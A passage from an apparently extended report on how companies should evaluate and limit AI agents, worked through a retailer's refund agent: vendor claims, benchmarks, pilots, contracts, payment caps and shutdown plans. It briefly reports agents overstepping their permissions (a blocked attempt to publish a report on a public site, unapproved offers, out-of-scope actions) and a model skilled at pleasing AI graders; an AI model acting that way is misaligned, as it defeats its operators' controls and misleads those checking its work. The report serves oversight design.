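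These findings are consistent with each other if appointing an officer does little by itself and the officer's power matters more. For the refund agent, naming an owner who cannot refuse the launch or switch the agent off would probably add little safety. It could even reduce safety slightly if the security team and the refund staff stopped checking things because they assumed the owner was doing it.

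### Copying rivals

Executives also watch what other companies do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers sometimes ignore what they know and copy one another's investments to protect their reputation with future employers. This can be rational for the manager even when it wastes money.

Two retailers are considering the same refund agent, and everyone initially thinks it has a 60% chance of paying off. At each retailer, an executive tests the agent privately. Half of all executives are good judges, whose tests are right 90% of the time. The other half's tests are right only 50% of the time, so the average across all executives is 70%. Nobody knows which executives are the good judges, not even the executives themselves. The first retailer's test goes well, and the retailer buys the agent.

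The other retailer's test goes badly. Its executive can infer from the rival's purchase that the rival's test went well. The two results cancel out, so the chance of success returns to 60%. If this executive mainly wants to look like a good judge, buying is the better choice, because it will prove right 60% of the time and refusing only 40%. A good test would have led to the same purchase, so the test had no effect on the decision. If a failure costs twice what a success earns, the purchase loses money on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2), and an owner with the same information would have refused.

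The example uses the version of the theory in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000). Scharfstein and Stein had thought that managers would copy one another only if good managers tended to make the same mistakes. In that case, a manager who fails along with everyone else can blame bad luck, but one who fails alone looks incompetent. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers generally copy one another even without this condition, although shared mistakes strengthen the tendency. AI agents may well produce shared mistakes, because companies that buy from different vendors can still depend on the same AI developer's model.

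An executive who copies a rival may be acting for the company's good. A rival's purchase is evidence about an agent if the rival tested it, and an executive who cares only about the company should take that into account. The evidence is weaker if the rival was copying too, since ten retailers may all have bought the agent because of one good test.

The theory predicts that approvals will come in waves, that proposals will rely heavily on naming competitors, and that a company's own pilot will make little difference once its rivals have deployed agents. It also predicts that companies will be too cautious before then, since the first to deploy an agent has nobody to share the blame with. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), a study of how social norms affect attitudes to AI, supports this in a different setting. Choosing AI increased people's regret, but less so when using AI was the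 norm. Peers and supervisors influenced regret about equally. The study also cites earlier research in which seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. A board might therefore resist agents for too long and then approve several in a hurry.

There is little direct evidence yet that this is happening with agents. A wave of approvals could also mean that agents had become good enough to buy. Stronger evidence would be companies that deployed agents after their rivals did, even though their own pilots had gone badly. Public statements are a poor source of such cases because a company under competitive pressure may exaggerate its use of AI.

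### When haste makes sense

A board may be right to hurry. If an agent would save money, each month of delay loses those savings and whatever the company would have learned from using it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that adoption among large US companies had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. At companies that had built AI deeply into their business processes, profitability followed a "J-curve", falling at first and rising later. If the initial fall is unavoidable, a company that starts earlier gets through it earlier.

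However, the study found little effect on productivity, and companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways. An executive can also use the J-curve to defend a failing project by saying that the gains are still to come. Companies that would have to build their own models might do better to wait until a vendor sells what they need. The study cites research on computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that most possible uses were not worth the cost if companies had to build the models themselves.

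Whether the retailer should launch quickly depends on how much a delay would cost and what losses it would prevent. Suppose the refund agent would save $40,000 a month and thorough testing would take three months, so the delay would cost $120,000. If a serious fault would cost $1 million before anyone noticed it, testing is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 12% chance of catching such a fault in time. If the retailer can cap the possible loss at $100,000, testing would cost more than it could save, and launching at once is the better choice. This calculation leaves out harm to customers that the retailer never has to pay for, such as valid claims the agent refuses. Counting that harm would justify more testing.

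It also assumes that the retailer loses only the savings by waiting. Some executives would say the retailer loses its place in the market too. That is plausible for a company whose agent improves with data that rivals cannot get, but much less so for one whose refund agent any competitor can buy from the same vendor.

An executive may have different financial incentives from the company. If their bonus depends on this year's returns, a three-month delay could cost them a lot of money, while a fault that appears in two years may be their successor's problem. Directors can allow for this by asking for the estimated costs of waiting and of a serious fault before they hear the recommendation, and by asking whose pay depends on the launch date.

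## Testing a vendor's claims before approval

The retailer's executives need figures to weigh an agent's savings against the cost of a serious fault, and at first most of those figures come from the vendor. The vendor knows its product better than any customer does, but it also wants the sale. Its claims usually concern the agent's autonomy, accuracy, savings or security, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

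| Claim | What a vendor often offers | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles requests from start to finish | A rehearsed demonstration | A log of its actions on requests the retailer picked, showing every point where a person stepped in |
| It is accurate | A benchmark score, or an average from other customers | Results on a random sample of the retailer's own past requests, with several runs of each |
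| It saves money | A case study | The full cost per correctly settled request, for the agent and for staff |
| It is secure | A certificate, or a report that attacks failed | An outside team's attacks on the retailer's own setup, with the number of attempts and successes |

### Agent washing

Agent washing means selling older automation as agents. Gartner (2025), a technology research firm, lists AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes) among the products relabelled this way. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents were "real". It also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls.

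Both numbers are an analyst firm's judgement. The announcement doesn't list the 130 vendors or describe the test they passed, and nobody can check the forecast before the end of 2027. Part of the reasoning is also dated, because Gartner argued that the models of the time were too immature for complex business goals, and models have improved a great deal since. Even if the forecast comes true, the result will be hard to interpret, because cancelling a project after a poor pilot can be a good decision.

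Gartner's later figures mostly concern adoption and satisfaction. In an October survey by Gartner (2025), 45% of marketing technology leaders who were piloting or using agents said that vendors' agents fell short of the business performance they promised. Agent washing probably doesn't explain all of this, because half of the leaders said their own organisations weren't technically ready for agents. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations have deployed agents. In May, Gartner (2026) repeated the warning about agent washing for supply chain planning software, but gave no new count of vendors. It said vendors claiming full autonomy in that field before 2027 were overstating what was possible.

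The May statement is more useful for its account of what autonomy would require. Planning software would have to generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out without a person, whereas many current products don't reorder their goals or adapt how they carry out a task. The retailer can test for autonomy with a request that fits no standard path, such as one from a customer who is sending back items from two orders, paid for one order with a gift card, and wants to exchange the other. A scripted bot will probably pass this to a person or force it into the nearest category. An agent should look up both orders and work out separate steps for each, and the retailer can check the log to see whether it did.

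A product that fails this check may still be worth buying. Gartner considers older automation well suited to simple, repetitive tasks, and a fixed rule that refunds any unopened item within 30 days is cheaper and easier to check than an agent. The retailer's main loss would be paying an agent's price for it. Mislabelling is worse for safety when a vendor calls a product that can issue payments an "assistant", because the proposal may then end up in too low a risk tier.

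### What a benchmark score measures

Vendors often quote a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, as evidence of accuracy. The score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next.

The size of this effect is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, so the choice of harness can change which model looks best.

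ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference between the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its report on an earlier model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score.

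Both scores are legitimate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for letting a model retain its reasoning, as OpenAI's customers can. ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But the retailer's vendor runs the model in its own harness, with its own tools and instructions, so a score the AI developer obtained in a different setup is weak evidence of how the vendor's product will perform. Puzzle games also have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike a dispute over a damaged coat.

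Benchmarks also lose value with age. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a correct fix should pass, and for a time it was the usual measure of coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one case the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected fixes that worked. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of certain problems or their original fixes, which were public and had probably entered the models' training data.

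The audit's flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the set. If they were unsolvable, a model could not honestly score above about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from memorization. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some of those have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, so flaws can raise a score as well as lower it.

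Vendors also choose which benchmarks to show. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the charts in OpenAI's November launch as "somewhat selected" to look favourable, and adds that such charts always are. A vendor's score is still useful for ruling out a weak product. For finer comparisons, the retailer's own past requests are a better test, because they are private and closely resemble the work. The retailer should withhold some of them, because a vendor that has them all can tune the agent to them.

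### Success on every run

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested agents on everyday office tasks involving coworkers. The best agent, running on GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of tasks in a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs each, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. On half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something it was not supposed to do in at least one failing run, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer. For a company, a mistake like that is worse than an unfinished task, because a customer may hold the company to the offer.

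Other benchmarks from 2026 show the same pattern with weaker models. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model five times. Its overall quality score hardly changed (the standard deviation was less than one point out of 100), but 16 of 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a stable average for an agent that treats identical customers differently from day to day.

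A single demonstration can mislead. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. Someone who saw only the first run might have thought the model was nearly ready for use.

The retailer can measure this by running each of 200 past requests five times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests comparing the consistency of outcomes, paths taken and costs separately. An agent that reaches the right refund by a different route each time is harder to audit, and one whose running costs vary is harder to budget for. When the outcomes differ, the retailer should find out why before it blames the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan between runs as possible causes. The retailer can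 fix ambiguous instructions itself, for example by replacing "within a reasonable time" in its returns policy with a number of days.

### From one step to a whole task

Vendors sometimes quote accuracy per step, which sounds better than accuracy per task. Suppose the refund agent takes 20 steps to settle a request and gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it completes the whole task correctly with probability

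0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of requests, or 9,000 of the retailer's 50,000 a month, would contain at least one error. To get 99% of whole tasks right, the agent would need about 99.95% accuracy per step.

Errors are often not independent. Suppose they all fall on the same 1% of requests, perhaps those written in a language the agent handles poorly. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but the agent completes 99% of requests. At the other extreme, no request contains more than one error, and the agent completes 80%. If the agent doesn't correct its errors, the true figure must be between 80% and 99%, so assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

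The *CoworkerBench* results suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success on each run, the agent would have passed all three runs on about 32% of tasks. It did so on 50.0%, because it could do some tasks reliably and others only rarely. The comparison is rough, since the 68.2% covers more tasks than the 94 with three runs. This clustering helps a buyer who can tell in advance which requests are difficult and send those to employees.

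Correcting errors also raises the success rate. If a check of the order total catches and repairs half of all errors, the effective accuracy per step rises to 99.5% and the success rate to about 90%. But errors in some steps can't be repaired, and a check after the payment is of little use. Executives who see a per-step figure should ask for the directly measured success rate on whole tasks, which doesn't require assuming that steps fail independently.

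### What a clean pilot can prove

In a pilot, the agent works on real requests for a limited time. A good design for the retailer is to have the agent and an employee decide each request separately, with only the employee's decision taking effect. The employee should not see the agent's answer, to avoid automation bias. Another person then settles any disagreements. Ideally people do this grading, at least on a sample, because Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The executive committee should also set the pass mark before the pilot starts. Otherwise, a department that wants the agent will be tempted to accept any score.

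Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests this way without a serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the agent may have been lucky. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 requests without an error is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the pilot rules out only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*. In a month of 50,000 requests, 3 in 1,000 would mean 150 serious errors.

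The 150 is an upper limit, and the actual number could well be zero. But if the board will accept no more than five serious errors a month, or 1 in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to show that the agent meets that standard. Few pilots are that large. A company that can't run a large enough pilot can cap the agent's payments so that each error costs less, or keep checking samples of its work after launch.

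OpenAI's launch announcement reports a test of whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its commercial version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but a buyer needs the number of trials to judge how common failures could still be. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, while zero in 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%.

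The rule of three also assumes that the pilot's requests are a random sample of future ones and that someone notices every serious error. Even a random sample can miss rare cases. If one request in 2,000 involves a forged receipt, a pilot of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none, though the agent will receive about 25 a month after launch. A pilot in March also misses the returns that follow Christmas. The retailer can add such cases to the pilot, as long as it reports their results separately from the random sample's.

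Hostile users are a more serious problem because a sample can't be used to estimate how often they will succeed. Someone who finds wording that makes the agent pay will use it again and share it, so the error rate can jump overnight. The retailer needs paid testers who know how the agent's defences work and will attack it, including with prompt injection. A security certificate is a poor substitute because it usually covers how the vendor runs its own systems, not how a stranger could manipulate the agent.

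Finally, a pilot tests only one version of the model. If the vendor changes the model afterwards, as GitHub did with the default models in its coding assistant, the 1,000 clean cases are evidence about a version the retailer no longer uses. The retailer can easily rerun the pilot's requests after each update if it keeps them as a permanent test set.

The retailer can also use a pilot to check the claimed savings. Suppose the vendor forecasts savings of $40,000 a month on 50,000 requests. If employees have to recheck one request in ten at $3 each, that costs $15,000 and leaves $25,000, before any cost of repairing mistakes. The vendor may also count a request as "resolved" when the customer stops writing, although some of those customers have given up. To catch this, the retailer could follow the silent run with a live one, assign requests at random to the agent or to staff, and compare total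 costs, repeat contacts and complaints a month later.

### Terms in the contract

The pilot's results are useful only while the product stays the same, so the contract should require notice before the vendor changes the model, the tools or the agent's standard instructions. Thirty days might be enough to rerun the test set. Ideally, the retailer would also have the right to stay on the old version until the new one passes, though a vendor that licenses its model from an AI developer may be unable to promise this, because the developer could retire the model.

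Access to logs matters almost as much. The retailer needs records it can copy and keep of what each customer wrote, what the agent did in response and which model version was running. Without them, it can't check samples or answer a customer who disputes a refusal. Audit rights let the retailer or an outside firm inspect the vendor's controls. They should include permission to attack the agent in tests, because a vendor's standard terms may forbid it.

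A liability cap limits what the vendor pays if the agent causes a loss, often to the fees for a set period. If the retailer pays $10,000 a month and the cap is a year's fees, the retailer bears at least $880,000 of a $1 million loss caused by a fault. At the approval stage, executives mainly need to know the cap so they can compare it with the largest loss the agent could cause. Caps also affect how careful each side is, which the discussion of company liability covers.

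The exit terms should let the retailer leave without penalty if errors exceed an agreed rate, and take its data, logs and written instructions with it. They should also provide for the old agent to keep running while a new agent or newly hired staff take over. A small customer may not get any of these terms from a large vendor, but it can respond by giving the agent less authority.

### False claims and US enforcement

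The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, including false claims vendors make to customers about AI. In September 2024 it announced several cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and an order made final in February 2025 bars it from claiming that its product performs that well unless it has evidence.

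Workado's case is closer to the retailer's problem. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had developed the tool on academic writing, and in independent testing on general text it was right only 53% of the time. The order against Workado became final in August 2025 and requires the company to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims. That same month the FTC sued Air AI, which sells software that makes phone calls, alleging that its claims about earnings and refunds had cost small businesses millions of dollars.

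In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not false claims about its performance, so the reversal doesn't suggest that vendors may now exaggerate freely.

These cases give vendors a reason to keep evidence for their claims, but they offer buyers little protection because they come after the sale and the payments can be small compared with customers' losses. The 2024 settlement with Evolv is an exception. The FTC accused the company of overstating what its AI-based weapons scanners could detect, and the settlement gave certain schools the right to cancel their contracts. A careful buyer would have negotiated that right at the start.

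## Deciding how much authority to give an agent

Once the retailer knows roughly how often the refund agent makes mistakes and what the vendor will pay for, it has to decide what the agent may do without asking. A sensible order is to state the task, list the ways it can fail, sort the agent's actions by the harm they could do, and set limits on those actions. The retailer then names someone who is accountable for the agent and someone who can stop it, agrees which results will change the agent's authority, and decides what goes to the board.

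IMDA's framework covers much of this. Singapore launched it in January 2026, and the government's statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Following it is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework describes technical controls in detail and includes many case studies, mostly about companies' own systems, but it has little on money and gives no method for choosing a payment limit.

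### The task and the permitted actions

"Handle refunds" is too vague to approve as a description of an agent's authority. A usable description would limit the agent to deciding claims on orders from the past 90 days, and to four actions: reading the order, refunding the card used for payment, refusing with a reason, and passing the claim to an employee.

The retailer could instead list only what is forbidden. That leaves the agent more flexible, but it fails when the agent does something nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. A list of permitted actions would have ruled out the attempt in advance, though such lists need upkeep and send more unusual cases to staff.

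An agent can also do too much with a permitted action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to. The refund agent might refund a whole order when the customer complained about only one item, so the statement should limit refunds to the items in the claim.

IMDA advises enforcing limits in the surrounding systems rather than in the agent's instructions. Payment software can reject any refund above $2,000 even if the model ignores a written rule against it. The limit also has to cover other ways of paying the customer, because agents tend to try another method after a refusal. An agent that cannot refund $2,500 to a card might issue a gift card for the same amount.

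IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That ceiling is reasonable but can be too high. A clerk who may refund $2,000 handles perhaps a hundred claims a day and would probably notice if they all looked odd. The agent handles about 1,700 a day and could make the same mistake on each.

### How it can fail, and who is harmed

IMDA lists five kinds of harm: wrong actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It asks companies to judge how likely and how severe each would be. Its risk factors don't separate losses to the company from losses to other people, but the difference matters for refunds. The retailer loses money when the agent pays an invalid claim, but the customer loses money when the agent refuses a valid one, and the retailer's accounts show that mistake as a saving.

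An agent can do harm while meeting its target. Sharma gives the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates so hard that a critical supplier collapses. A refund agent judged only on cost would score better each time it refused a valid claim.

The list should also distinguish ordinary errors, which are scattered among the requests, from shared failures, in which a single cause makes many decisions wrong at once. The cause might be a bad update or a trick that spreads among fraudsters. A pilot measures ordinary errors fairly well, but a shared failure may never occur during it.

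Refund staff know the common frauds and can draw up a first list in an afternoon. IMDA also recommends threat modelling, in which specialists work out step by step how an attacker could misuse the system. Threat modelling takes longer and costs more, but it is probably worth it for an agent that reads messages from strangers and pays out money.

### Sorting actions by loss and reversibility

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes classifying actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The system blocks the dangerous ones, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. For the retailer, the result might look like this:

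| Action | If it is wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Customer data may leak | No, once it has leaked | Allow, only for the order in the claim |
| Refund up to $2,000 | The retailer loses the payment | Rarely in practice | Allow, within a daily total |
| Refund more than $2,000 | The retailer loses more | Rarely in practice | An employee approves |
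| Refuse a claim | The customer loses the money | Yes, if the customer appeals | Allow, with an appeal to an employee |
| Change bank details | A thief may take over the account | Often too late | Block |

If the categories are too coarse, the system blocks safe actions. If they are too fine, maintaining them becomes a job in itself.

IMDA's best example is Dayos, a software company that let an agent handle the company's internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and may not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A reviewer audits a selection of the automated cases every two weeks.

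The example also shows that reversibility is easy to misjudge. Dayos puts password resets in the fully reversible group. The company can reverse the reset, but if the agent gives an impostor a new password, nobody can undo what the impostor reads before the next audit.

### Why human approvers stop checking

IMDA calls for a human checkpoint on payments. If a cautious retailer took this literally and had an employee approve every refund, the evidence suggests it would be less protected than it expected.

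Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. Employees guarding real systems might do better. Anthropic's figures on customers are harder to interpret. Customers approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, possibly because people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, or just because plans more often need changing.

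*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier and later reviews by 400 people of code written by AI agents, using 11,429 real reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the researchers did not measure its quality directly. But comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose, which fits declining attention somewhat better than it fits improved code.

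*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests why people who approve an agent's actions can miss its mistakes. They have to follow a fast stream of actions, and seeing the agent's answer first makes it harder to form an independent one. The better the agent works, the less practice they get at spotting and fixing its mistakes. Uninformative prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

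Having an employee approve every refund is also expensive. Suppose the employee costs $30 an hour and spends one minute on each refund. Reviewing 50,000 refunds a month would then cost $25,000. If the agent makes 150 ordinary errors at $100 each, even a perfect reviewer would save only $15,000, and one who caught 13.6% of them would save about $2,000. Full review might pay for itself if it exposed a failure affecting many refunds early, but checking a small daily sample could do that for less.

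*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of prompts:

- **Always allowing** an action after the first approval is easy, but it gradually widens what the agent can do unchecked.
- **Approving a plan** instead of each step asks for fewer decisions. The retailer could approve a rule for a whole class of claims, though a mistake in the rule would affect all of them.
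- **A sandbox**, a closed environment in which the agent can act freely, cut prompts in Anthropic's coding agent by 84%. It has to be set up correctly, and a refund has to leave the sandbox to reach the customer.
- **Automated screening** sends only risky actions to a person. It promises both safety and few prompts, but the check itself can fail, and Anthropic's missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

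People can approve fewer of an agent's steps and still watch it closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. This works for someone watching one agent write code, but it would be much harder with 1,700 refunds a day, so the retailer needs alarms to alert employees to unusual ones.

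Where the retailer still requires human approval, it can rotate the approvers and audit long runs of consecutive approvals, as Yu and colleagues suggest. IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low overrule rate could mean a careless approver or a good agent. The retailer can find out which by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the approver catches.

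### Setting limits with expected losses

The retailer can compare limits by estimating expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The figures here are invented. The agent saves $3 on each of 50,000 requests a month, or $150,000. It makes 150 ordinary errors a month, the highest number consistent with an error-free pilot of 1,000 requests, and these cost $15,000 in total. There is also a 1% chance each month of a shared failure that lasts five days.

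About 8,333 requests arrive in five days. If the agent can refund up to $2,000 on each and nothing caps the total, the failure could cost about $16.7 million. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $167,000 a month, so the project loses money on average:

$150,000 − $15,000 − $167,000 = −$32,000

Now suppose the payment system stops the agent once it has paid out $50,000 in a day. The failure can cost at most $250,000, and the expected loss is $2,500:

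$150,000 − $15,000 − $2,500 = $132,500

The limit on loss matters far more here than average accuracy. Even if the agent made no ordinary errors, the uncapped project would still lose about $17,000 a month. Ordinary errors account for only $15,000 of the $182,000 problem, so an executive committee that discussed only the error rate would overlook most of it.

The $16.7 million is a worst case in which every request draws the maximum refund. After a bad update, the agent would more likely refund what each customer paid. At an average of $100 per request, the failure would cost $833,000, and the uncapped project would gain about $127,000 a month. The cap would then add only about $6,000 a month on average, and its main benefit would be protection against the worst case.

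A cap also has drawbacks. A limit of $50,000 a day allows about $30 per request and suits only a retailer whose daily refunds normally total less than the limit. When the agent reaches the cap, customers with valid claims have to wait for an employee, and after Christmas this might happen every day. But with a looser cap of $200,000 a day, the expected loss is $10,000 and the project still gains $125,000.

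The retailer could instead lower the limit on each refund to $200. That would reduce the worst case to about $1.7 million and the expected loss to $17,000, but employees would have to handle every larger claim. The lower limit would also do little against a thief who splits one large claim into many small ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Each small claim can look fine, so the retailer also needs to check the customer's total.

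Another option is to stop the failure after one day, which would cut the uncapped worst case to $3.3 million. But that depends on someone noticing and acting, whereas a cap in the payment system applies automatically.

In one of IMDA's cases, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, caps how much its payroll agent can pay out. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a maximum total, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. Payroll is predictable, so a small margin is enough. Refunds vary more, and IMDA does not explain how to choose the margin or weigh it against the possible loss.

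### When nobody knows the probability

The 1% is the weakest figure in the example. Young (2026), in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, quotes Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, as saying that the errors and risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood". The retailer can check how much the answer depends on its guess:

| Monthly chance of a shared failure | Monthly result with no total cap | Monthly result with a $50,000 daily cap |
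|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $118,000 gain | $134,750 gain |
| 0.5% | $52,000 gain | $133,750 gain |
| 1% | $32,000 loss | $132,500 gain |
| 5% | $698,000 loss | $122,500 gain |
| 10% | $1.5 million loss | $110,000 gain |

Without the cap, the project breaks even when the monthly probability of a shared failure is about 0.8%, and nobody can tell whether the actual probability is above or below that. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 370 months (roughly 30 years) without a shared failure to be confident that it was below. One month of records from a vendor's 370 similar customers would not be equivalent, though the vendor might claim it is, because a single bad update could hit all of them at once, so the records are not independent.

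With the cap, the project breaks even at a probability of 54%, so the board can approve it without knowing whether the true probability is 0.1% or 10%. When nobody knows the probability, directors should ask for a limit that makes the project worthwhile at every plausible value, and then ask whether the company could bear the largest loss the limit still allows. If no practical limit passes both tests, the agent should only make suggestions for now.

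The second test matters because a project that is profitable on average can still ruin the company. If the chance of a shared failure is 0.1% a month, the uncapped project gains an average of $118,000 a month, but a small retailer might not survive a $16.7 million loss. A year without a shared failure would not show that the risk is low, because even at 1% a month, the chance of such a year is 89%.

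### Harms that no payment cap contains

Suppose a bad update makes the agent refuse every claim for five days. Payments fall to zero, so the cap never takes effect, and the agent refuses more than 8,000 customers. The retailer needs an alarm for unusually low payments as well as high ones. It should also audit refusals separately, because some customers will give up without complaining.

A payment cap also doesn't limit the harm from leaked customer data, written promises the agent makes, or a pattern of refusing people who write in poor English. The retailer can limit the first two by restricting the agent to one customer's records at a time and having it choose from approved wording when it makes an offer. Unfair treatment is harder to limit, because each refusal may look reasonable and the pattern appears only when someone compares groups of customers. If the retailer can't measure such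 a harm, it should be slower to take decisions away from people, even if the expected loss looks low.

### An owner, and someone who can stop the agent

The head of customer service is the natural owner of the refund agent because that executive understands refunds and controls the staff. But a bonus tied to the savings could give the executive a reason to keep the agent running despite doubts about it. Naming the security chief instead would remove that conflict but put someone in charge who knows less about customers. It is probably better to keep the head of customer service as the owner and let others, including an employee on duty at weekends, stop the agent without the owner's permission.

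IMDA recommends having a way to take agents offline and refusing actions by default when human approvers can't be reached. It also sets out each team's responsibilities, but doesn't discuss whether the person who can stop an agent should be independent of the people who benefit from its use.

Stopping the agent is realistic only if someone can take over. If each request takes an employee six minutes, the retailer would need about 167 hours of work a day, or roughly 21 people. Keeping them all on standby would defeat the purpose of the agent. A cheaper plan is to have a small team decide a share of claims every day, train other staff to join it during a shutdown, and accept that refunds will be slower for a while. The team would also preserve the skills that IMDA and Mitchell and colleagues expect companies to lose. The retailer should rehearse a shutdown before launch, because managers will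 hesitate to stop the agent if that leaves customers without an answer.

### Results that change the agent's authority

A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises a guide that cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published in May 2026. The guide recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually. IMDA gives similar advice and lists events that should trigger a review, such as a model update or worse performance.

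Neither that summary nor IMDA's framework specifies what measured results should lead a company to widen or end an agent's authority. Stability Solutions, one of IMDA's cases, has employees check outside messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this control as the agent improves, but gives no measure of improvement. A company that doesn't set such a measure in advance will tend to make the decision when it is keen to save money.

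The retailer could have auditors check a random 1,000 decisions each month and agree on rules like these before launch:

- **Widen:** After three months with no more than three errors each and no serious incident, the executive committee may consider a higher limit.
- **Narrow:** After a month with six or more errors, refunds above $200 go to employees until someone finds the cause.
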